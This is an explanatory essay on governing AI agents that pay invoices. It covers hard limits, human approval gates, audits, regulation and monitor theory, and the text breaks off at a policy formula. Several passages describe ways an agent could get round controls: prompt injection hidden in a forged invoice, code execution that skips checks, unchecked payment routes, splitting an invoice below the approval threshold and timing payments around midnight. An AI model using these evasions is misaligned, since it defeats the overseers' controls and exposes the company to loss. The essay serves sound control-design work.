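# Enforcing governance rules inside the transactions of AI agents: hard limits, human approval and later audit

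## How an agent moves money, and where a rule can act

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out, for example to search a database, fill in a form or call a bank's programming interface. If its tools include a payment service, a company card or the key to a blockchain account, the agent can move money. Companies already have rules about who may spend money, how much, and with whose signature. But a rule in a policy manual or in the model's written instructions does not by itself stop a payment. Software or a person between the agent and the bank has to check the payment and be able to refuse it. Otherwise, a mistake can be found only later, in the books.

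In the 1980s an expert system helped American Express to authorise credit, and neural networks later scored transactions for fraud (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026). Those systems judged payments that people had started, whereas an agent can start one itself. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, the note by Davidovic and Tourpe published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes this change as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Adoption is still at an early stage, and current products differ in how much of a payment they let an agent handle. An agent from the software company Coupa prepared payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, but a person or a separate system had to release the money (PYMNTS, *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*). In Visa's October 2026 pilot with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust, agents initiate and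 complete business invoice payments without human authentication (Smith, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*).

Anyone who sets up such an agent has to sort the company's rules. Some can go into the payment system as conditions the agent cannot bypass. Some need a person to review the payment before the money leaves, and others can wait for an audit. Where a rule belongs depends largely on how a payment travels and where somebody can still stop it.

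At a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays suppliers' invoices. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day, and a person must approve any payment above €2,000. The agent proposes to pay €4,800 to a listed supplier whose account number has just changed. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or somebody may have forged the invoice.

### From the invoice to the record

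The agent first reads the invoice. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice, which the sender controls, in the same text. A rule at this step might be an instruction such as "confirm any change of bank details before paying". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that such an instruction makes a bad payment less likely but enforces nothing, because nothing prevents the payment if the agent goes ahead. The agent may misread the instruction, or follow a contrary one that a fraudster has hidden in the invoice (prompt injection). Checks that run inside the agent's own program have a related weakness, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them.

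Next, the agent proposes a payment, specifying the payee, account number, amount, currency and purpose. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, want the agent to produce this proposal as a structured object with fixed fields, which they call a financial action intent. The agent still controls what goes into the fields, but no money has moved yet, and outside software can check the proposal against a rule. For example, the software can check whether a €4,800 payment is within a €5,000 limit, though these fields don't show whether the goods arrived.

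A payment service, run by the company or its provider, then authorises or declines the proposal. It compares the proposal with the agent's mandate, the recorded authority that sets what the agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. This changes what authorisation means. Existing systems require a payment order to be traceable to a clearly authorised instruction from the account holder, as Payment Expert (2026) says in its report on the IMF note. With an agent, the account holder has authorised a range of payments and may never have seen this one. A rule at this step can stop the payment only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

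An authorised proposal is only data until a bank credential, card number or cryptographic key turns it into an instruction that a bank or network will accept. Whoever holds the credential controls this step, which is normally the last point at which the company can stop the payment on its own. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, therefore recommends placing spending caps, approved counterparties and time windows as close as possible to the wallet (the software that holds the key), where they can be enforced even if the software coordinating the agent misbehaves. Signed authorisations and smart-contract wallets are ways to do this. In Gong's view, judgements such as whether a supplier is appropriate, and not merely allowed, will often have to be made elsewhere.

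The bank, card network or blockchain then settles the payment. It may apply its own checks, including card and wallet limits, but the company's rules can no longer affect the payment unless the payment system offers a way to cancel or dispute it. Davidovic and Tourpe see the main risk here. They worry more about an adaptive system that can make irreversible payments without proper controls than about the use of probabilistic reasoning itself.

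Last, the company and its bank keep a record. A rule applied to the record cannot stop the payment it describes, but it can lead the company to narrow the mandate before the next one. The record has to begin before the payment. Gong and colleagues distinguish between evidence from before the action (the mandate, the version of the policy, the limits, the approvals) and evidence from after it (the settlement reference, the fees, the delivery, the reconciliation with the accounts). The company needs the first to show that someone had authority to pay and the second to show that the payment took place.

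These steps make up the transaction pipeline. One product may cover most of it. Tipalti, for example, advertises a single agent that connects invoice capture, coding, approval, payment and reconciliation, and lets the customer choose which activities need a person.

### Advice, limits, gates and audits

An advisory rule is one that the agent or a person is told to follow but that nothing in the pipeline enforces. With a hard limit, a component outside the agent's control checks the transaction and refuses it if it breaks the rule. An approval gate holds the transaction until a person accepts or rejects it. An after-the-fact audit examines the records once the transaction is complete, to detect errors, correct them or assign responsibility.

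| Control | When it acts | Who decides | Can the agent proceed regardless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory rule | While the agent or a member of staff works | The agent, or that member of staff | Yes |
| Hard limit | After the proposal, before execution | The people who set the rule in advance; software applies it | No, if every route to execution passes the check |
| Approval gate | After the proposal; execution waits | A person, looking at this payment | No, on the same condition |
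| After-the-fact audit | After execution | An auditor or manager | Yes; the payment has already gone |

A hard limit still depends on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they set the limit. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that thresholds and sanctions lists reflect policy choices, and that only their application is mechanical. The approval gate also needs a mechanical rule to determine which payments wait, which in the example is the €2,000 threshold. Kaptein and colleagues accordingly treat human approval as an action that a system of rules can call for, and they focus on deciding when to ask and what to show the person being asked.

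Many products on sale fall between these definitions. For example, BILL's software compares invoices with a vendor's billing history and flags unusual ones at the approval stage, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*. The flag is useful to an approver, but on its own it is advice, because the payment stops only if somebody acts on it.

### Every route, and both halves of the check

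The table's condition that every route to execution passes the check is known as complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They intended it to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For a company that pays invoices, the routes might include a card number saved in a browser, a second bank connection kept for emergencies, or another agent with wider limits. If the agent can use any of these routes unchecked, it can bypass the €5,000 limit, whatever the payment service does.

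Vendors claim complete mediation. According to The Paypers' *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing*, every action by Basware's agents passes a central policy engine and a series of gates before execution. Even if that is right, it covers only routes inside Basware's platform, and the customer has to close the others. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their framework, since an agent that can execute code might call a payment interface directly. They assume that the architecture intercepts the agent's actions and leave complete interception as an open problem.

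Checking a payment also involves two separate jobs, deciding and enforcing. In the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, a policy decision point evaluates the rules and computes a decision, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision when a request arrives. In the example, the component that compares €4,800 with the limits decides, and the component that holds the bank credential enforces. If the agent holds the credential itself, the payment can go out even when the decision point has correctly refused it.

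Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checking software and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without the check. Gong and colleagues add that the executing component should verify the authorisation itself rather than rely on the agent's report that it complied. They also say the authorisation should fit one exact payment, since otherwise an agent could get approval for one account number and then submit another.

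A check that was correct when it was made can become outdated. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since. An approved-supplier list is such a remembered result. Someone verified the supplier at the old account number, and relying on the list applies that approval to later payments, where it may no longer be valid. The relevant facts can also change between the check of a particular transaction and its execution, which is called state drift.

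### When the check does not answer

At some point the payment service will be down or the supplier list will not load. A system that then refuses transactions fails closed, and one that lets them through fails open. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of security concepts, describes failing open as a software weakness in which the product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to it.

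Saltzer and Schroeder favoured the closed default partly because its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in one that works by exclusion tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This favours a list of approved suppliers over a list of banned ones, because a legitimate supplier missing from the approved list will ask why it hasn't been paid, while a fraudster missing from the banned list won't report the mistake.

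When a check fails closed, suppliers wait, discounts lapse, and anyone able to crash the check can halt the company's payments. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves counted denying use to legitimate users as a security violation. Kaptein and colleagues still regard failing closed as the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires the guarantee. Gong and colleagues would pair it with a manual process that the firm plans before an outage, with named levels of authority, required evidence and later reconciliation, because staff under pressure will otherwise improvise one that nobody controls. An approval gate can fail open less obviously, for example by releasing a payment after a day because the approver is on holiday and has not replied.

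### The €4,800 payment

The hard limits come first. The payment of €4,800 is below the €5,000 limit on a single transaction, so it passes. The daily limit is a history-dependent rule, one whose result depends on what the agent did before. The check refuses the payment if the agent has already paid out more than €15,200 that day. The payment passes the approved list if the list holds only suppliers' names, but the check refuses it if the list pairs each name with an account number. That refusal stops a fraud if the invoice is forged. If the supplier really has changed banks, it is a false block, the refusal of a transaction that the owner would have wanted. The software cannot tell which case it is from the account number alone.

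A human approver might catch the problem. The €4,800 payment is above the €2,000 approval threshold, so if it passes the limits it waits for approval, and the approver can phone the supplier on a number already on file. But the approver needs a reason to call. Dan Schonfeld, finance chief of the approval-software company ApprovalMax, says in The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* that approvers rarely lack the authority to reject a bill but often lack the information, which sits in another system. His claim is plausible, though he has a product to sell. The product checks for unusual changes in amount, billing frequency, account coding and currency, but a new bank account is not among the changes named. Zip, another vendor, advertises bank account validation at the point of payment, which is closer to what this case needs.

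An agent could avoid the gate by splitting the invoice into three payments of €1,600, each below the €2,000 threshold for single payments. The daily limit would not stop them either, because their total of €4,800 is well under €20,000. To catch the split, the company needs another history-dependent rule, such as one that adds up the day's payments to each supplier and compares the sum with €2,000.

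If a later audit is the only control, the payment goes through. At the end of the month, an accountant compares the account numbers paid with those in the supplier file. If the file still holds the old number, the accountant can see the mismatch. If somebody updated the file from the forged invoice, the numbers match, and the first sign of the fraud may be a payment reminder from the real supplier.

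Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control compromise recording, in which a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace prevention. Their example was a tactical plan. If its owner learns that it has leaked, a new plan can make the old one worthless to the enemy. The company has no such remedy for €4,800 that a fraudster has already withdrawn. But if the agent books the invoice's cost to the wrong department, the accountant can move it a month later without any loss.

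## Why the rules are usually kept apart from execution: institutional documents and surveys

The rule that would have stopped the €4,800 payment can be built into the payment service, or it can be written only in a finance manual and the agent's prompt, where it can't block a payment. Organisations leave it there partly by design, because they want the people who oversee spending to be different from the people who spend. The other reasons have more to do with cost and with who owns which system.

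### People who act and people who oversee

Segregation of duties is an old accounting control that divides a transaction among several people so that nobody can both make an improper payment and hide it. One employee might add suppliers to the supplier list, another approve invoices and another release the money. A dishonest clerk who invents a supplier then needs a colleague's help to pay it. Business banking software commonly enforces part of this control at execution by requiring a second user to approve a large transfer before it is sent.

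So a company can segregate duties and still enforce its rules inside the transaction pipeline, but segregation of duties does give it a reason not to let one agent hold several of these roles. If the same agent reads invoices, updates the supplier file and submits payments, a forged invoice can lead it to change the supplier's account number and submit a payment to the new account. Dividing the work among three agents may help less than dividing it among three people, because if the agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, text that misleads one may well mislead the others.

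In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors revised its "three lines of defense" into the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibilities across an organisation. First-line staff deliver the product or service and manage the risks of doing so. In the example, they are the accounts department that runs the agent. Second-line staff, such as risk and compliance officers, advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal auditors, the third line, give the board an assessment independent of management. They do not run the processes they audit, because they would then be judging their own work.

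This arrangement tends to make different people responsible for the rule and the payment. For example, a compliance officer drafts the spending policy, the accounts department configures the agent, and an auditor later samples the payments. The officer may know the rule best but have no access to the payment service. However, the model covers people's responsibilities, not where software should check a rule. The Institute allows an organisation to combine first-line and second-line roles, but insists that internal audit be independent of management.

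The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives similar advice for AI in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The report recommends that staff who did not help design or develop an AI system monitor it after deployment, to promote objectivity, and that institutions document who is responsible at each stage. A bank could follow both recommendations and still run an agent whose spending limits exist only in its prompt.

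### Policies written for people

A company's spending policy might tell employees to confirm any change of bank details with the supplier, unless there is an emergency and the finance director agrees to skip the check. An experienced clerk can apply that rule, but software cannot until somebody decides what counts as confirmation, how the payment service receives the director's agreement, and what happens when the director cannot be reached. Some of these questions have no answer that suits every case, and the exception for emergencies means the company does not have to answer them in advance.

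A language model can read a manual pasted into its prompt, but it may not apply the manual as a human clerk would. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that, under the FSB's final guidance, firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. In its earlier draft, the FSB had suggested that institutions could adapt their human-resources controls as they used more agents, and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped that idea from the final version, published on 15 October 2026.

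Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) similarly warned that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents, in guidance covered by ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. They also noted that if a company gives an agent broad permissions to do its job, an attacker who takes over the agent gets the same permissions.

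An agent's actions and capabilities can also change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final FSB report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Suppose a policy committee approves an agent that reads invoices, and three months later an engineer connects it to the bank. The committee did not approve payments, but the policy document will not stop the agent from making them.

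### Cost, delay and control of the network

The easiest rule to add is a sentence in the agent's prompt. The person who manages the agent can add it the same day, without new software or the bank's agreement, but the prompt does not enforce it.

A hard limit requires access to the payment path, which an agent's builder rarely controls. One firm may develop the model, another sell the agent, and the customer configure it, while a bank and a payment network move the money. Each can restrict only its own part. The bank in the example may let the company cap each transfer but not the running total for each supplier. To catch an invoice split into three, the company then has to build or buy a service between the agent and the bank, and take the bank credential away from the agent.

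Information can also get lost between these firms. Developers describe their products in model cards and system cards. The FSB draft points out that such a card may explain how a developer built an agent but not how a financial institution can integrate it safely, including which constraints and guardrails it needs. An institution that can't get enough assurance from its supplier has to compensate, and the draft suggests extra testing, a restriction to low-risk uses at first, or stricter approval for certain actions. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, the institution may decide not to use the product.

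In a project announced in 2026, the banking software supplier FIS and the AI developer Anthropic are building an agent for financial-crime investigations with two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank. Amalgamated has said that its human investigators will keep authority over decisions such as whether to file a report of suspicious activity, according to a working paper by Malka Sprung that accompanies GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*. The supplier can build an agent that links its conclusions to their sources, but the bank still decides what to file. Sprung discloses a pending patent application and a commercial interest as the founder of GOLDAi, whose prototype implements parts of the architecture that the paper recommends.

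A check in the live path also takes time. Software can compare an amount with a limit in a fraction of a second, but an approver who needs three minutes for each payment can decide only 160 in an eight-hour day, with no breaks and no other work. The FSB draft suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example. The draft says institutions may need AI tools to help with the monitoring as they put AI to more uses, with people responding to the alerts.

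Software can also halt the business if a limit fails closed. Managers notice such a stoppage the same day, but the fraud the limit would prevent may never happen. That gives them an incentive to leave the limit out even when it would pay for itself over several years. Institutional documents can show that such pressures exist, but they do not measure how much each one matters in a particular firm.

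### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A regulator could change these incentives by requiring a check before execution, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mostly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

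A stop button acts on execution only when somebody presses it, and an agent can pay a forged invoice within seconds, before anyone has a reason to press it. For most systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to install a component that refuses a transaction, or to hold every transaction until a person approves it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some law-enforcement, migration, border and asylum uses can be exempt. Article 14 requires this kind of approval gate for no other action.

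Many payment agents will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not paying a supplier's invoice. An agent that decides on consumer loans could therefore come under the article, but the agent in the example would not be covered merely because it moves money.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. Major duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the European Union gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, as Sprung recounts in the paper accompanying GOLDAi's response. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

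### The FSB's sound practices, draft and final

The FSB's draft of 10 June 2026 addresses payments much more directly. Most of its twelve practices concern matters such as board oversight, accountability, data, testing and monitoring, but the part on human oversight lists controls for agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. Institutions can require human approval, or authorisation by two people, above a certain value. They can restrict an agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction. They can also keep an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

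The value threshold is an approval gate. The access restriction goes further and helps achieve complete mediation. A bank that adopted the restriction strictly could not let agents complete payments on their own, which Visa's pilot allows. The draft also recommends that institutions give agents only the permissions they need for their tasks, and it describes "kill switches" that let people halt a system or return its work to human staff. Together, these controls would amount to enforcement at execution.

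But no bank has to adopt these practices, because the FSB has no power to bind financial institutions. It presents them as a menu of options, not as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. Institutions are to apply them in proportion to their size and complexity and to the risk of each use. The transaction controls appear in a list of steps that some institutions take, alongside milder ones such as spot checks of generated text. Some entries also do not specify a method. For example, the draft recommends defining which actions an agent may not take, which a bank could do in a payment service or in a prompt.

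The final guidance is firmer on agents, which the FSB attributed to the feedback it received, growing interest among financial institutions, and the distinct risks that agents bring. According to CNA, the FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such a rule is an approval gate if the payment service detects the trigger and holds the payment, but it is only advisory if the agent has to recognise the situation and ask.

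Some respondents to the consultation wanted more precise demands. *Stephen T independent response* notes that the draft itself acknowledges that overriding an agent's actions, or repairing their effects, can be difficult or impossible. It therefore calls for tested deactivation in material or high-risk cases, as one of five additions meant to turn aspirations into controls that somebody can examine. The reasoning is sound, because an untested kill switch may not work when a bank needs it, although even a tested one can't recover a settled payment.

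GOLDAi asked the FSB to add a practice that would amount to enforcement at execution. Before an AI system takes any consequential action, the institution would have to explicitly determine that the action may go ahead. A record would identify who requested the action, under what delegated authority, which policies and facts applied, and the resulting authorisation with any conditions. This is the opinion of one respondent with a product to sell. The FSB (2026) undertook to publish every response unless the respondent objected, so publication does not imply that the Board agrees.

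American bank regulators have so far left the choice of controls to the banks. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on faulty statistical or financial models. According to Sprung, the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing rapidly. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes from its definition of a model. An agent that proposes payments and a fixed limit that blocks them may therefore both fall outside the guidance, although Sprung cautions that a statistical component inside the agent, such as a classifier, may still need to be governed as a model. The agencies expect banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

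Sprung also discusses a framework for AI risk, led by the financial industry, that the US Treasury released in February 2026. It contains 230 control objectives, with examples of evidence that a bank meets them. It has no legal force of its own, but Sprung expects it to influence the evidence that auditors and supervisors ask for. A bank could produce much of that evidence as documents. Sprung considers it an open question whether such records merely describe what an agent did or form part of the mechanism that decided whether it could act.

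### What firms report about themselves

In a recent survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agents, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The article puts the share scaling up agents or transforming work with them at 23% and the share running pilots at 29%. These figures add up to 52%, so they must be shares of all respondents, although the article's wording suggests they are shares of the adopters. On that reading, pilots make up more than half of the reported adoption.

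Other surveys give very different numbers because they cover different uses. PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of the trade outlet PYMNTS, found that 95% of large financial services firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. In separate research, it put adoption at 25% for API orchestration and integration, the work of connecting software systems through their programming interfaces. The lower figure is more relevant here because an agent needs such a connection before it can pay anyone, although a firm can use AI to connect systems without letting an agent send money through them.

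In the same research, 30% of firms named poor or fragmented data as their largest obstacle to further deployment. Such data would also hamper a hard limit. If three departments each keep their own supplier list, the payment service has no single list to check against.

According to the FSB draft, which draws on surveys and on the authorities' contacts with industry, banks are generally adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management, including fraud detection and document automation. They remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing business, partly because they find it hard to explain what a model has done.

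These figures measure adoption, not whether a rule actually constrains an agent. A survey that asked directly about spending limits would not settle that either. A manager who reports a €5,000 limit on the company's agents may mean a cap at the bank or a sentence in the prompt, and may not know which. Firms with well-run programmes may also be more willing to answer, which would make firms in general look better than they are. And a firm cannot report a route it has forgotten, such as the emergency bank connection that an agent could still use. Testing the limit requires trying to send €5,001 with the agent's credentials by every route the agent could take.

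### Who writes the rule, and where it runs

There is a good argument for keeping some people away from execution. An automated check can only compare a payment with a rule. A compliance officer can question whether €2,000 is a sensible threshold for approval, whether a supplier got onto the approved list through a bribe, and whether the company should be buying the goods at all. She will probably do so more freely if nobody judges her by how quickly the invoices go out.

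An independent reviewer can also examine the people who approve payments, since they are badly placed to notice patterns in their own decisions. The FSB draft recommends analysing these patterns and investigating cases where approvers consistently accept an agent's recommendations without modification, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also recommends investigating frequent overrides, which may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goals.

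Independence also protects the rule from being changed for convenience. If the accounts department writes, installs and maintains the payment limit, it can raise the limit when it is busy, and the payment service will then enforce the new figure.

A company can have software apply a rule to every payment and still keep the rule independent, because independence concerns who writes, tests and changes it. The risk department would set the €5,000 limit, and engineers would install it in the payment service. Neither the agent nor the accounts department would have permission to alter it. Internal auditors would test the limit by attempting payments it should block, and would review every change to it. The overseers could still question the limit, but the agent would be bound by it until it was changed.

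GOLDAi makes much the same case. The response holds that human accountability works well when people design rules, govern how others encode them and handle the cases that software refers to them, but works badly when people try to review every output in real time. It cites a case study in the FSB draft, in which an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The agent proposes rules rather than payments, but the bank still separates proposing from authorising. There is less evidence for the wider architecture. Sprung reports that a working implementation meets the paper's own requirements, but does not claim to compare it with other designs. The paper therefore supports the claim that such a system can be built, but does not show whether banks that use one lose less money.

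Moving the rule into software also creates work for the overseer. Somebody has to translate the policy into code, and the software then enforces that person's interpretation. If the policy sets a limit of "€5,000 per payment", an engineer has to decide whether that includes tax and which exchange rate applies to an invoice in dollars. A compliance officer who can't read the code depends on the engineers she is supposed to check, unless she can test the software with sample payments.

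If the risk department owns a limit, it may also have to operate it. When the limit blocks an urgent payment on a Friday evening, for example, the department has to decide whether to lift it. The Three Lines Model allows this, since second-line staff may help manage risk. Internal auditors should not make such decisions, because they would later have to judge them.

These difficulties are manageable for a fixed amount such as €5,000, and the need for independent oversight is no reason to leave the figure in a prompt. The rule about changed bank details is harder because it has an exception for emergencies. The company can divide the rule so that the payment service holds every payment to a changed account and a person decides whether the exception applies. Sprung accepts that a human decision can serve as the institution's authorisation, provided that the reviewer has proven identity and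 delegated authority, sees the relevant evidence, follows a defined process and leaves a record. Someone who approves by reflex, or without time to examine the evidence, does not meet that standard.

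## Theory: which rules can be enforced, and when enforcement is worth its cost

A payment service can enforce a €5,000 limit because it sees the amount before the money leaves. A company using the service may also want its suppliers to deliver what it has paid for, but no check on a payment can guarantee that. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules such a check can enforce. Even when a rule can be enforced, enforcing it may cost more than it saves, a problem economists have studied mostly in connection with the law.

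### Rules a monitor can enforce by refusing a step

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most protections in operating systems. A payment service usually declines only the one payment and lets the agent carry on. Schneider found that a monitor that may notify the program of a refusal instead of terminating it can enforce the same rules as one that always terminates it.

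Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done and is about to do, not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three requirements from this. The rule must apply to each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may repair the breach, because the program could stop before reaching that step. Every breach must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to act.

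Computer scientists call a rule that meets these requirements a safety property. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Formally, let G be the set of acceptable runs, finite or infinite. G is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ belongs to G. Schneider's theorem states that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The €5,000 limit is a safety property because once a run contains a payment of €5,001, the agent has broken the limit, and a later refund does not change that.

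The rule that the supplier must eventually deliver fails the test. Even if the goods have not arrived after three years, they could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite history proves a breach. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

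A deadline helps only partly, because the company's software can then report a late delivery but cannot prevent it. "The supplier delivers within 30 days" is a safety property, since a breach is evident on day 31. But a monitor enforces a rule by stopping the step that would break it, and it cannot stop the thirtieth day from passing. Schneider therefore notes that his theorem holds in only one direction and that some safety properties are also unenforceable, because the monitor does not control the events involved.

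The company can get closer with a rule that lets the agent pay only after the warehouse has recorded the goods. The agent could then break the rule only by making a payment, which the payment service can refuse. However, the new rule is stricter and also blocks deposits that suppliers reasonably ask for. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a rule indirectly by enforcing a stricter one, though this also forbids some acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything.

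Other rules can't be enforced by a monitor because checking them requires comparing runs. A bank might want its trading agent not to use confidential news of a takeover when it chooses what to buy. Detecting a breach would require knowing what the agent would have bought without the news, and the history of a single run doesn't contain that. The bank can instead use a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as barring an agent that has opened the takeover file from trading in either company's shares. Schneider gives an example of the same form, in which a program may not send messages after it has read a file.

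### Rules that depend on earlier payments

Schneider describes enforceable rules with a security automaton, a machine that keeps a record of the relevant history (its state), updates it at each step, and rejects any step for which it has no permitted transition. For the daily limit in the running example, the state is only one number, T, the total paid so far that day. The payment service allows a payment of x euros if T + x is at most 20,000, and then adds x to T. At midnight it resets T to zero.

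Suppose the agent proposes five payments of €4,800 on the same day, each to a listed supplier and each with a manager's approval. Each is within the €5,000 limit. The first four raise T to 4,800, 9,600, 14,400 and then 19,200. The fifth would bring it to 24,000, so the daily limit blocks it, although a payment of €800 would still go through. The fifth payment may be identical to the first in every field and differ only in its history, so a check that looks at one payment at a time cannot apply this rule. Basin (2012) counts history-based access rules among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce.

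The written rule does not define "per day", but the automaton needs an exact definition. If it means a calendar day, the agent can make four payments of €4,800 just before midnight and four just after, sending €38,400 within minutes. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this, but the service then has to store the time and amount of each payment instead of a single total.

Simultaneous payments cause a different problem. With T at 14,400, two agents might each propose €4,800 at the same moment. If both checks read the total before either updates it, both payments pass and the company has paid €24,000. For records that several agents share, Kaptein and colleagues consider it enough for most rules if the copies agree after a short delay. They say the most sensitive rules may need strict agreement, which slows coordination. A spending total is one of these stricter cases, so the service should reserve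 the €4,800 as part of the check, before it looks at the next proposal.

A rule can also depend on the order and timing of events. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a state machine for bank transfers by agents. When an agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves from idle to pending approval, and someone with a manager's role has 60 seconds to approve. If no approval arrives, the machine can report a violation to the part of the system that restrains misbehaving agents. This prevents unapproved payments only if the transfer order is held back from the bank until a manager approves it. If the order goes out as soon as the agent calls the tool, the machine only detects an unapproved payment a minute later.

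Wang and colleagues accept that the machine may miss a violation when reports of events reach it late, but they claim it will never report a false one. They prefer missed violations to false reports because they think halting legitimate work by mistake is often the worse error. The claim that it never reports a false violation looks too strong. If a manager approves in time, after 55 seconds, but the message takes another minute to arrive, the machine will already have reported a violation that did not occur.

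### Holding an action back and releasing it later

Software between an agent and a bank can refuse a proposed payment, keep it in a queue, add a step that the agent left out, or release several steps together. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) analysed monitors with these powers, which they call edit automata.

Bauer and colleagues give the example of a market in which customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. A customer who has taken three apples and not yet paid has broken the rule that customers pay for what they take, but the next step can repair the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding back the taking until the matching payment follows, then releasing both as one transaction. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and aborts. Because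 the customer might have paid a moment later, Bauer and colleagues say that the automaton enforces the rule conservatively.

The company in the running example could use the same method to ensure that every payment has an entry in the accounts. The payment service would hold the payment until the agent files the entry, and then send the payment and post the entry together.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows how far this method extends. In the paper, a monitor must be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeys the rule. Edit automata can meet both requirements for every safety property that a computer can check and that allows a program to do nothing. They can also meet them for a wider class, called infinite renewal properties.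 An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Rules about completed transactions have this form, because the history complies with the rule again each time a transaction ends.

Transparency is defined relative to the rule as written, so a perfectly transparent monitor can still produce a false block, as when it refuses the €4,800 payment to a supplier who really has changed banks.

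Even these monitors cannot enforce some rules. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually release every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before releasing the last, some resource is always open, and a monitor waiting for all of them to be released would wait forever. The same problem arises when a company always pays its next deposit before the previous delivery arrives.

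A more practical obstacle is that a monitor cannot hold back an action and still get the outside world's response to it. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of email. A monitor cannot hold back a message, let the program receive a reply to it, and then decide whether to send it. Likewise, a supplier who ships only after the money arrives will not respond to a payment in a queue. Nor can a monitor always supply the missing step itself. Bauer and colleagues point out that if two parties have agreed to exchange signed documents and one refuses to sign, the monitor cannot sign for that party without the party's private key. The buyer's software therefore cannot enforce the supplier's eventual delivery.

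Approval gates work by holding an action back, so they are exposed to state drift, meaning that conditions can change while the action waits. By the time a manager approves a payment in dollars, the exchange rate may have moved or the early-payment discount may have expired. Ligatti and colleagues briefly mention this problem for actions that depend on time.

### Policies on the whole path

Schneider's monitors answer yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues want a check that can also express doubt, and they define a policy as a function with four inputs:

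π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

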